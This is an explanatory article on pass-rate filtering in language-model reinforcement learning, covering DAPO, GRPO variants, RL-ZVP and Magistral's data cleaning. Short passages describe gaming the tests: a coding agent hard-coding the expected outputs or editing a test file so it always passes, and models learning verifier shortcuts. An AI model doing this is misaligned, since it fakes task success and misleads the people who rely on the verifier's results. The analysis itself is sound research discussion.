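# Pass-rate filtering and unsolvable training items in reinforcement learning for language models

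## What a pass rate measures, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, and most openly released reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, depend on it. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that started from reinforcement learning on human feedback and replaced the reward model, a second network trained to score answers, with a simple verification function.

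Pass-rate filtering developed alongside reinforcement learning for language models. Developers have a model attempt each question several times, then drop the questions it never gets right and usually those it always gets right. This saves computing time. It also removes some questions that no model could get right, because the answer key is wrong, a test is broken or part of the question is missing, so it can look like quality control.

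### One step of training

A training item is a problem or task together with a verifier, the check that decides its reward. "Problem" is the usual word in mathematics, and "task" is the usual word in work with coding agents, which are models that edit and run code. In mathematics, the verifier is typically a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer. In coding, it is a suite of tests that runs on the model's code.

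At each step the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same item. The rollouts for one item in one step form a group, and the group size, written G, is often 8 or 16. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the rewarded rollouts more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the procedure as a cycle: sample several answers to several questions, move the model towards the correct ones, and repeat on the same data.

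Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for the update. It compares each rollout with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. If two of eight rollouts pass, the average reward is a quarter. The two that passed are well above it, so the update makes them more likely. The six failures are slightly below it and become a little less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every rollout is exactly at the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A group whose rewards differ is said to carry gradient, which is the direction in which the update moves the weights.

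The pass rate of an item is the share of its rollouts that the verifier accepts. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the average correctness of the rollouts. This is a natural shorthand, but the pass rate is an average of the verifier's verdicts, which match correctness only when the item is sound. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, note that the pass rate shows whether rollouts on a task earn any reward, but not whether they deserved it.

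A pass rate depends on more than the item. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems into never solved, sometimes solved and always solved, using eight rollouts each. Swapping one model for another, with the same problems and the same output length limit, moved 32.3% of the problems into a different class. A pass rate therefore means little without the model, the number of samples and the length limit that produced it.

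Developers use pass rates to filter items in two ways. An offline difficulty filter measures pass rates once, before training, and removes items from the dataset. According to the textbook, many developers keep only items that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time, judged from perhaps 16 samples. Dynamic sampling drops every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail during training, then samples more items until the batch is full. Items dropped this way can return later, when the model has improved, while items removed by an offline filter are gone for the whole run unless the developers measure pass rates again.

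### Why an item may show no passes

A never-solved item has no accepted rollout in a stated number of samples from a stated model. Some of these items are unsolvable, meaning that no legitimate attempt can earn the reward, but others have nothing wrong with them. The following causes all produce a pass rate of zero. Examples without a named source are invented.

The reference answer may be wrong. Suppose the stored answer to "How many prime numbers are below 30?" is nine. The correct answer is ten, so every correct rollout scores 0. Real datasets contain cruder faults. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes multiple-choice training items with no valid answer among the options, and others in which part of the question was mistakenly included as an option and marked as the correct answer.

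A verifier may reject a correct attempt, an error called a false negative. For example, a task may ask for a function that computes a person's current age from their date of birth. If its test was written in 2024 and expects 24 for someone born on 1 January 2000, every correct program has failed it since 1 January 2025. Answer checkers in mathematics have a similar fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. An item is unsolvable if the verifier rejects every correct attempt. If it rejects only some of them, the item is partly mislabelled and will usually show a few passes.

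A problem may lack information needed to solve it. An example is "A pump delivers three litres a minute. How long does it take to fill the tank?" The tank's capacity was in a drawing that somebody left out when copying the problem, so the reference answer of 40 minutes can't be derived from the text. In coding tasks, a bad test can be hard to distinguish from an incomplete statement. If a test calls a function by a name that the task never mentions, either the test or the statement could be at fault. Zhang and colleagues usually repaired the statement by adding the missing requirement and left the test unchanged.

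A model may fail a problem because the output limit is too low. A counting problem with several hundred cases might take about 20,000 tokens to work through. If the limit is 16,000, every rollout breaks off before the answer and scores 0, even if the reasoning up to that point is sound. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. They had already removed most of the easy problems from the set.

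The problem may instead be hard for this model. Suppose a geometry problem can be solved only by drawing one particular extra circle, and the model thinks of it once in 20 attempts. Eight attempts will then all fail about two times in three. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses the same success rate to argue that problems with zero successes in eight attempts can include some the model is able to solve, since a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

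Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how often this happens with a small model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They looked at 218 difficult problems that an earlier selection rule had set aside because they earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. The model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 new attempts at each. Low pass rates were also hard to reproduce. With eight samples per problem, if one lists the problems that have a pass rate of at most 10%, then draws new samples from the same model and lists them again, about 63% of the problems on either list should appear on both. Reaching 80% takes about 40 samples per problem. These figures come from one small model and one dataset, but many filters use eight or 16 samples.

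The share of zero pass rates due to each of these causes varies by dataset. Zhang and colleagues audited one sample of coding tasks and found that faulty tests affected most of the never-solved ones. This result doesn't necessarily apply to competition mathematics, where short numerical answers are easier to check correctly.

### Why an item may show some passes

An attempt usually passes because the model solved the item. Attempts can also pass for other reasons, which matter more for training because an item with some passes and some failures produces a gradient.

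A rollout may match the reference answer by luck. On a question with four options, a blind guess matches it one time in four, whether or not the reference is correct. A rollout can also make an error that leads to the same wrong answer as the reference. In the prime-number problem above, a rollout that leaves out 2 arrives at nine and is rewarded for matching the faulty reference, while correct rollouts get no reward. The update then pushes the model towards the mistake.

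Tests may be too weak. For example, if a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the only test supplies a list that is already in order, a function that returns its input unchanged will pass. A model may also exploit the tests. A coding agent that can open the test file could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or it could edit the file so that the test always succeeds.

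A false positive is an attempt that the verifier accepts even though it is wrong or did not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as a false positive depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, not just a correct result, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. A shortcut is any way to earn the reward without doing the intended work, such as guessing the answer or exploiting the tests.

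Over a long training run, a model can learn to use a shortcut, but it cannot learn to be lucky. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors, which do not depend on anything in the response, from systematic ones, which follow some feature of it, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce such a feature, and GRPO raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, so a shortcut that works in one rollout out of eight may work in most of them some hundreds of steps later. Guessing falls between luck and shortcuts, because a stray guess leaves little to imitate, but a model can learn the habit of skipping the work and naming a plausible answer.

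Some data pipelines nevertheless treat a pass as evidence that the item is sound. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a collection of science questions in which some answer keys were wrong. To screen the questions, the developers had a strong model attempt each one and kept it if the answer matched the key. About 80% passed on a single attempt. The model got four more attempts at the rest, and a single match was enough to keep a question. This recovered a further 8% of the dataset. The inference is reasonable for a model that usually answers correctly, since it seldom matches a wrong key by accident. It is weakest for the questions that needed extra attempts, because four blind guesses at a four-option question include the option marked correct about two times in three.

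In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a weak and a strong model 16 times each on every item and discarded the items on which the weak model had the higher pass rate. On inspection, these items often had wrong reference answers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the weak model had memorised the faulty questions together with their answers in earlier training.

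### What a filter does with each kind of item

The table below sets out what happens when developers drop never-solved items and do nothing else.

| Kind of item | Typical passes | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and learnable | Some | Stays and teaches the intended skill |
| Valid but very hard for this model | None, or one now and then | Mostly dropped, along with whatever it could have taught later |
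| Unsolvable and never passed | None | Dropped |
| Unsolvable but passable by a shortcut | Some | Stays and rewards the shortcut |
| Partly mislabelled: some correct attempts pass, others fail | Some | Stays and rewards details that should not matter |

With few samples, very hard items and unsolvable ones both show a pass rate of zero, so no threshold on pass rate can separate them. With more samples, the hard items eventually show a pass and the truly impossible ones stay at zero, but guesses and shortcuts also get more chances to pass.

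Dynamic sampling also drops groups in which every response passes. If a shortcut lets the model pass an item every time, that item stops contributing to updates, but only after the model has learned the shortcut.

The filter also prevents little harm when it removes an unsolvable item that never passes. Under GRPO, a group of eight failures doesn't change the model, so such an item does little besides waste computing time. Removing it tidies the dataset and speeds up training.

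Pass-rate filtering was meant to save time from the start. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced dynamic sampling under that name in *DAPO* and present it as improving "training efficiency and stability". They argue that as a model improves, more groups consist entirely of passes, which leaves fewer useful items in each batch and makes the updates noisier. The textbook makes much the same case for offline filtering, that a model can learn only where there is a gradient. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) calls the practice routine and compares it to the theory of examinations, where a question that every candidate passes or every candidate fails cannot tell the candidates apart. None of these arguments depends on whether the answer key is right.

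In most published recipes, any defense against bad items is a side effect of the filtering, but some filters are meant as quality control. Cheng and colleagues also dropped every item that their strong model failed 16 times out of 16, explaining that such items are often ambiguous, wrongly labelled or otherwise unfit for training.

Whether the side effect is worth relying on depends on whether pass-rate filtering removes all the impossible items or only some, and on how many hard but valid items it removes with them. It also depends on whether items that only a guess or a shortcut can pass stay in the training data because a rollout occasionally passes them.

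## DAPO: dropping all-fail groups during training

After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, other laboratories struggled to reproduce the results of its reinforcement learning. One team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used plain GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The trained model scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same starting model. In March 2025 the team published *DAPO*, a training recipe whose changes to GRPO together raised the score to 50, with dynamic sampling giving the largest single gain.

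*DAPO* introduced its filtering rule because easy problems produced more and more all-pass groups as the model improved. The rule drops those groups and also groups in which all 16 rollouts fail. *DAPO* gives no separate reason for dropping the all-fail groups.

### The procedure

One training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of problems from the dataset.
2. The current model writes G rollouts for each problem. In DAPO, G is 16.
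3. The verifier compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.
4. The program counts the matching rollouts in each group. It keeps the group if the count is above 0 and below G, and drops it otherwise.
5. If it has kept fewer than 512 groups, it draws more problems and repeats steps 2 to 4.
6. Once it has 512 groups, it computes the advantages and updates the model.

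Step 4 is the filter, which the paper writes as a constraint on the training objective: 0 < (number of rollouts equivalent to the reference answer) < G. The constraint uses the reference answer even if that answer is wrong.

The team tested its changes by adding them one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024. Ignoring rollouts that hit the length limit raised the score to 36, a looser cap on how fast unlikely tokens can gain probability raised it to 38, a gradual penalty for excessive length to 41, and a different way of averaging the loss over tokens to 42. Dynamic sampling came last and raised it to 50. Eight points on a 30-problem test is between two and three problems, although the team averaged over 32 attempts at each. The gain from dynamic sampling might also have been different if the team had added the changes in another order.

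Some of the items that the filter dropped could easily have been faulty. To make answers easy to check, the team had a language model rewrite problems so that each answer became an integer, and reports that most of the rewrites were satisfactory. The paper's worked example contains a mistake. The original problem is to find the smallest x for which x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0 has a real solution, and the answer given is 11 − 2√6. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius √72, so the right answer is 11 − 6√2. The rewritten problem is to find the sum of the three integers in the answer. The new reference answer is correct by luck, because 11 + 2 + 6 and 11 + 6 + 2 are both 19. If the problem had kept its original form, every correct rollout would have been marked wrong.

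### What an all-fail group contributes without the filter

GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, the number that decides how strongly the update raises or lowers the rollout's probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If passes earn a reward of 1 and failures 0, a group with 2 passes out of 16 has a mean reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. Each pass gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is 0, whether a wrong answer scores 0 or, as in DAPO, −1. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update, with or without the filter.

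Some versions of GRPO also include a KL term, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Beyond Variance* (2026) points out that this term still acts on a unanimous group. DAPO leaves out the KL term.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses the same point as a formula. If k of G rollouts pass, the size of the update from that group scales with √(k(G − k))/G. This is 0 when all rollouts pass or all fail, and it peaks at 0.5 when the group is evenly split. With one pass out of 16 it is 0.24, so a single pass, whether earned or lucky, moves the model about half as much as an even split.

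Dropping an all-fail group mainly frees space in the batch. If only 100 of 512 groups have mixed rewards, the update averages 100 useful contributions with 412 zeros, which makes it small and noisy. Dynamic sampling replaces the zeros with more mixed groups. It does not reduce generation for the dropped item, because the model has to write all 16 rollouts before the program can check whether they all failed.

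### Where the filter removes a real signal

The argument above holds only if every failed rollout gets the same reward, which isn't always true in DAPO. DAPO adds a length penalty to the correctness score, starting at 16,384 tokens and growing to a full point at 20,480. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong, but 12 finish before the penalty starts and four reach 20,480 tokens. The rewards are −1 and −2, with a mean of −1.25, so GRPO would give the 12 shorter rollouts an advantage of 0.58 and the four longer ones −1.73. DAPO's filter discards this training signal because it counts only correct answers and drops any group that has none.

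Dropping the group is probably good when the item is unsolvable. The update would have rewarded 12 failures for being short, and enough such updates could teach the model to give up early. Format rewards can also produce a gradient in an all-wrong group, if some rollouts present their answer as instructed and others do not, unless a filter on correctness removes the group.

Algorithms without a group baseline are a more serious exception. Reinforce, an older and simpler method, uses the raw reward in place of the advantage. With rewards of 1 and −1, it makes every wrong rollout less probable regardless of the other rollouts in its group, so an all-fail group has a large effect.

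Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested whether that effect is harmful. They trained two models on NuminaMath, which has about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem. In one set of runs with LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, they changed Reinforce one component at a time. Removing all-wrong groups raised the training reward substantially, while removing all-correct groups had little effect. They call the version that removes both Reinforce-Rej. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 28.5 with the LLaMA model, against 24.2 for plain Reinforce and 28.4 for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base, the scores were 56.4, 53.9 and 56.3 respectively.

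Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it implicitly discards all-wrong groups. But in one of their runs, subtracting the group mean from each reward did not improve the training reward, even though it also reduces every reward in an all-wrong group to zero. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence for removing these groups under plain Reinforce than for their explanation of why GRPO works.

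The effect of dropping all-fail groups on unsolvable items depends on the algorithm. If the reference answer is wrong, plain Reinforce makes correct rollouts less probable each time the problem comes up, and dropping all-fail groups prevents this. GRPO with a binary reward doesn't have this problem, because every rollout in an all-fail group has an advantage of zero.

### The chance that an item stays in the batch

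Suppose each rollout on an item passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G pass with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The filter keeps the group in every other case, so the chance of keeping it is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a valid problem 2% of the time and G = 16, the first term, 0.02^16, is negligible. The second, 0.98^16, is about 0.72, so the filter drops the group about 72% of the time in one draw. Over ten epochs (passes through the dataset), the model makes 160 attempts. If p stays fixed, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^160, or about 4%.

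| Pass rate p | Kept in one draw, G = 8 | Kept in one draw, G = 16 | Dropped in all ten draws, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | under 0.01% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | under 0.01% |

Dynamic sampling affects hard problems less than a one-time filter does because it leaves them in the pool. A one-time filter that drops problems never solved in 16 samples would also have a 72% chance of removing a problem with a 2% pass rate, but the removal would last for the whole run. Mistral's recipe for its reasoning model Magistral includes this kind of permanent removal.

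Ten draws per problem is realistic. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on DAPO's 17,000 problems for 200 steps, with 512 kept groups per step. That is an average of about six kept groups per problem, and dropped groups add to the number of draws.

The pass rate will not stay fixed. Training on other problems may raise it from 2% to 10%, at which point the filter keeps most draws, or may lower it. Developers can also raise the chance that a group includes a pass. *MagicBeanStalk*, by Lu and colleagues, gives hard problems more rollouts. With 64 rollouts, the 2% problem has mixed rewards 73% of the time. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are, for problems whose groups have had all passes or all fails.

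*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the probability that a group is unanimous and reports that, at the worst point of training, 85% of groups were unanimous and so carried no gradient.

The formula depends only on p and G, not on the cause of the pass rate. If a problem has a wrong reference answer that a guess matches one time in 50, its p is 0.02, and the filter treats it exactly like the hard valid problem above. It will almost certainly enter the batch within ten epochs. When it does, typically with one pass out of 16, the rollout that matched the wrong answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

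### Does dynamic sampling improve training?

Later comparisons have been less favourable to dynamic sampling than DAPO's own. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With eight rollouts per puzzle, accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Each step also took over 25% longer with dynamic sampling.

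This was a small test of one model on one narrow task, and Lian shows the comparison only as a curve. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a prompt, leaving only inferior ones to compare with each other. DAPO's rule cannot do this because it keeps or drops whole groups, so either the explanation is wrong or the program did something different from DAPO.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *No Prompt Left Behind*, using dynamic sampling as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's dataset and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO scored 49.9%. GRPO with dynamic sampling scored 49.6% after the same number of updates, but needed roughly three to five times as many rollouts. With equal rollouts, it scored only 35.1%. At the start of that run, the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems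 in a batch, so most of the rollouts were probably spent finding groups to keep. With a 1.7B model and an easier dataset, dynamic sampling scored 32.9% against GRPO's 31.1% after equal updates, and 30.6% with equal rollouts.

The DAPO team anticipated the objection that filtering requires extra rollouts. It argued that these add little time when every rollout must finish before the update starts, because the few longest ones determine the wait. In its own runs, the model reached the same score in less wall-clock time with filtering. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on the hardware and on how many groups the filter has to drop before the batch is full.

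#### Stricter filtering

Some researchers think DAPO's rule is too permissive. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* proposes balanced filtering, which keeps a group only if its pass rate lies in a band around one half. The paper tests five bands. With a 3B model and 16 rollouts, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 did best, averaging 30.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 26.3 for plain GRPO. With a 7B model, the same band scored 41.8, compared with 39.6 for plain GRPO and 39.9 for dropping only groups whose rollouts all passed or all failed.

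Dropping only the all-fail groups made the 3B model slightly worse, at 24.9. One possible reason is that these runs also rewarded format and language, so all-fail groups still provided a training signal. Another is that the all-pass groups stayed and the batches became too easy. But the difference is small enough to be noise, since solving one more or one fewer AIME problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

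The paper's theoretical case is weaker than its experiments. The paper states that the distance between the starting model and the best model attainable under a KL penalty of weight β is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is greatest at p = 0.5. This expression is a good approximation when β is large, but it is not a lower bound in general. At β = 0.04, the value Lian cites for DeepSeekMath, the paper's exact formula gives a distance of about 12 at p = 0.5, well below the stated minimum of 78. The exact distance is greatest near p = 0.04, which would favour hard problems. The formula for the size of a GRPO update gives better support for the middle of the range.

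A narrow band filters out hard problems that the model occasionally solves, a drawback that the benchmark averages do not show. With 16 rollouts, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 requires between five and 11 passes. The problem with a 2% pass rate meets that condition about once in 90,000 draws, so it cannot contribute until training on other problems has made it much easier. At a pass rate of 10%, the chance is still under 2%. The band also removes problems that the model only rarely guesses correctly. If the model guesses blindly on a four-option question, however, the band keeps the question 37% of the time, compared with 99% under DAPO's rule.

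#### Penalties on hard problems

In August 2026 Gan and colleagues objected that, on hard problems, dynamic sampling trains the model to avoid the wrong answers it has seen and makes too little use of the rare correct ones. They base this on a proof that, among kept groups, filtering raises the average advantage of a correct rollout by a factor of 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and the average penalty on a wrong rollout by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). For a pass rate of p = 0.1 and G = 16 rollouts per group, the factors are 1.00 and 1.26. With eight rollouts the second rises to 1.92.

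The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. The filter drops a wrong rollout if the other G − 1 rollouts in its group are wrong too. This happens often on hard problems, and the dropped rollout's advantage would have been zero. Taking these zeros out of an average makes the average larger. The filter does not change the advantages in the remaining groups, and they still sum to zero within each group.

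The remedy they propose, DA3PO, may still be useful. It doubles the advantage of correct rollouts in groups with a pass rate below one half. On seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by about 5% over the best of the other methods, with both a 4B and an 8B model. The theorem isn't needed to explain this gain, since doubling the weight of rare successes changes the training signal. But DA3PO would also double the weight of rare lucky guesses. For example, if one rollout out of 16 happened to match a wrong reference answer, it would get an advantage of 7.75.

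### Learning from all-fail groups

Le and colleagues train on the unanimous groups that these filters discard. They found that such groups made up between 30% and 99% of each batch and that generating rollouts took about half the time of a training step, so ignoring the groups wastes a good deal of computation. Their method, RL-ZVP, works like GRPO when the rewards in a group differ. When the rewards are all the same, it replaces the zero advantage with one that depends on the model's uncertainty at each token.

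The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is close to zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. In an all-fail group, each token gets the advantage

−α × (highest entropy in the rollout − entropy at this token)

where α is a small constant, 0.1 in the best run. The token with the highest entropy gets no penalty and the most confident tokens get the largest. Le and colleagues reason that uncertain tokens are often the points at which a line of reasoning branches, and they want the model to remain free to try those branches again. In an all-pass group every token gets a positive advantage of α times its entropy.

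RL-ZVP averaged 55.1 on the six benchmarks with the 8B model, about five points above GRPO, and 33.9 with the 1.7B model, about three points above. Further runs with the 1.7B model tested parts of the method separately on three of the benchmarks. The full method scored 49.9 and GRPO scored 46.8. Removing the penalty on all-fail groups lowered the score to 47.8, so learning from failures accounted for about two points. Replacing the entropy weighting with a flat reward or penalty gave 46.9, almost the same as GRPO. As in the Reinforce experiments, penalising every failure equally did not help.

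Later papers have built on the idea. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports that, when training on unanimous groups alone, a different weighting of tokens beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with several methods for all-wrong groups, including LENS, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model is in it.

All of this assumes that the responses in an all-fail group are wrong. But if the reference answer to "How many prime numbers are below 30?" were mistakenly nine, a competent model would list the ten primes correctly in all 16 rollouts, and the verifier would reject every one. RL-ZVP would then lower the probability of nearly every token in those rollouts. It would most heavily penalize the tokens the model was most certain of, which here include the correct primes and total.

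The penalty can be larger than the one GRPO gives a failed rollout. At the start of training, Le and colleagues often saw entropies between 2 and 10 among the most uncertain fifth of tokens. If the highest entropy in a rollout is 5, a token of which the model is certain gets −0.5, while a failed rollout in a GRPO group with two passes out of 16 gets −0.38. Since the item stays in the pool and correct rollouts never pass, they are penalized again in every epoch unless the model begins to answer nine. Rewards then differ within the group, and the ordinary GRPO update reinforces the wrong answer.

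RL-ZVP also penalises correct replies to problems with missing information. If the model says it cannot determine how long a pump takes to fill a tank of unknown size, the penalty is largest where the model is most confident. LENS would have a similar effect because its penalty also increases with confidence.

The benchmark gains suggest that in these two datasets the benefit of learning from real mistakes outweighed any such damage. They give little guidance for datasets with more faulty items, such as the coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited, where most of the never-solved tasks had faulty tests. Leaving such items in the pool wastes rollouts under GRPO, but under RL-ZVP it would also penalize the model for correct work, so the developer would need to find the faulty items before training starts.

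## Magistral: filtering the dataset before training with a stronger grader

*Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral built the mathematics dataset for its first reasoning models, using language models as graders to clean the data before training. Mistral began with 699,000 problems. Format checks removed proofs, multi-part questions, and problems that were incomplete or had answers a program could not verify, which left 501,000. Mistral also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model has to produce the answer itself, which makes a blind guess much less likely to pass. Filtering by difficulty then removed 92% of the remaining problems, leaving 38,000.

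### Grading the problems twice

Mistral wanted problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for its model to learn from. It selected them in four steps:

1. Mistral Large 2, an older general-purpose model, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Mistral dropped the problems it never solved and those it solved at a high rate.
2. Mistral trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning. It used this model only as a grader.
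3. The new grader wrote 16 solutions to every problem in the original dataset, including those that the first pass had dropped. Mistral again dropped the easiest problems and the ones that remained unsolved.
4. Mistral dropped any problem on which a majority of the grader's solutions agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference.

Mistral added the second pass because, it argues, filtering with Mistral Large 2 alone would have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable. Suppose Mistral Large 2 solves a valid problem 1% of the time and the stronger grader solves it 20% of the time. By the formula for all-fail groups, all 16 samples will fail 85% of the time with the first model and 3% of the time with the second. An improvement of that kind is plausible because, in a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 24B model's AIME 2024 score from 32.2 to 62.5.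 But Mistral does not say how many problems the second pass recovered.

The grader could miss some wrong reference answers because it may have been trained on them. Mistral describes the majority rule only for the second pass, so the first pass could have kept problems whose wrong reference answers Mistral Large 2 had matched by luck. If the grader learned such an answer in training, its majority answer in the second pass might no longer differ from the reference, so the rule would not remove the problem. A grader trained on other data would not have this bias.

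As Magistral Medium, the larger of the two models, improved during training, Mistral made the dataset harder, partly by adding back complicated problems it had filtered out at earlier stages. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a more regular version of this, in which intermediate versions of the model filter the unused part of the dataset during training.

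Mistral does not break down the 463,000 problems removed by difficulty filtering into those that were too easy, those that were never solved and those removed by the majority rule, so its figures do not show how many unsolvable problems the pipeline caught. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues report the too-easy and never-solved problems separately. They started with 3.3 million mathematics problems and dropped those that a small model solved at least once in four attempts, which left 815,300. They then dropped another 355,700 (44%) because a stronger model failed all five of its attempts on them. The share could be quite different in Mistral's data, and Gao and colleagues do not say how many of the 355,700 were faulty.

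### When most solutions contradict the reference

Dropping never-solved problems removes a problem with a wrong reference answer only if no attempt matches that answer. The earlier question about primes has a faulty reference answer of nine. If 14 of 16 attempts give ten and the other two give nine, the pass rate is two in 16 and the problem stays. The majority rule removes it because 14 attempts agree on ten. The rule thus removes some of the items that an ordinary pass-rate filter misses, namely those that only a mistake or a guess can pass.

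The majority rule's reliability depends on how often the grader finds the true answer. If a majority means at least nine of 16 attempts, a grader that is right on 80% of attempts catches a wrong reference answer 99% of the time. At 50% it catches 40% of them, and at 30% less than 3%. The rule is therefore least reliable on hard problems, which the second pass was meant to keep.

The rule also removes valid problems if the grader tends to make the same mistake. Consider the question "How many different bracelets can you make from six beads, each red or blue?" The correct answer is 13. Someone who forgets that a bracelet can be turned over gets 14. If the grader has a 60% chance of making this mistake on each attempt, there is about a 72% chance that at least nine of its 16 attempts will give 14, in which case Mistral would delete the problem.

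*Magistral*'s benchmark results give a rough idea of how often the majority rule could remove valid problems. Mistral also trained a 24B model by reinforcement learning alone, which makes it similar to the grader. The model attempted each AIME problem 64 times, and its most common answer was correct on 26 of 30 problems from 2024 and 20 of 30 from 2025. The official answers to the other 14 problems are almost certainly right, so the majority rule could have removed up to 14 of the 60 valid problems, or 23%. The real share would be lower, because the most common answer need not account for more than half of the attempts. AIME problems are also harder than much of the data Mistral started with.

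Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took majority votes over 16 responses to each of 150 competition problems. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16 responses. The rule that removes never-solved problems would drop such a problem before the majority rule applied. Neither rule can distinguish it from a problem with a wrong reference answer, because in both cases the model keeps giving the same answer, which differs from the reference.

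A check of university physics problems gives more direct evidence. *Physics* (2025) examined 301 reference answers against which two models had both been marked wrong. The models agreed with each other in 168 of these cases. Independent derivations for 157 of the 168 turned up eight apparent errors in the references, of which six were confirmed. Deleting every reference answer where the models agreed on a different answer would therefore have removed about 25 sound references for each faulty one.

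Mistral's rule probably did better than that. The physics team had already audited its answers, so few errors were left to find, and its two models came from the same Qwen family and may have shared many mistakes. Two matching answers are also weaker evidence than nine out of 16. Wrong references are more common in a large, noisy collection, so a disagreement there is more likely to mean that the reference is wrong. Mistral also started with so many problems that it could tolerate losing some valid ones. But the valid problems its rule removes are those the model consistently gets wrong, and the model could have learned the most from some of them.

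### Rewriting code tests

For programming, Mistral used agreement between solutions to repair tests as well as remove them. It collected contest problems with tests and solutions listed as correct, and ran every solution on every test. If the outputs differed too much, it discarded the test. If the solutions mostly agreed but none produced the expected output, it assumed the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common one.

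This is a reasonable way to fix a test whose expected output somebody copied incorrectly. The collected solutions are better evidence than samples from one model, because different people probably wrote them and a contest may already have accepted them. But a contest can accept a program with a bug that the contest's tests don't catch. Suppose a task asks for the sum of a list, and every collected solution stores the total in a 32-bit integer. On a test whose correct output is 3,000,000,000, they all print −1,294,967,296. Because no solution passes and they all agree, the rule replaces the correct output with the wrong one.

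The corrupted task then stays in the training data. Mistral asked for solutions in both Python and C++ where it could, and an ordinary Python program would not overflow, so a correct one would fail the new test. Mistral scored each group on 20 tests drawn at random, so if the task has 100 tests, the corrupted one appears in a fifth of the groups. In those groups only a program that reproduces the overflow can pass, and if one does, the update rewards the bug. A mistaken majority in mathematics removes one valid problem, but here it keeps an item that sometimes trains the model towards the wrong behaviour.

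Mistral generated tests for problems that had none and used the same procedure. These problems are more vulnerable to a mistake shared by most of the solutions, because there is no original output to compare against and the mistake would become the expected output from the start.

### Other offline filters

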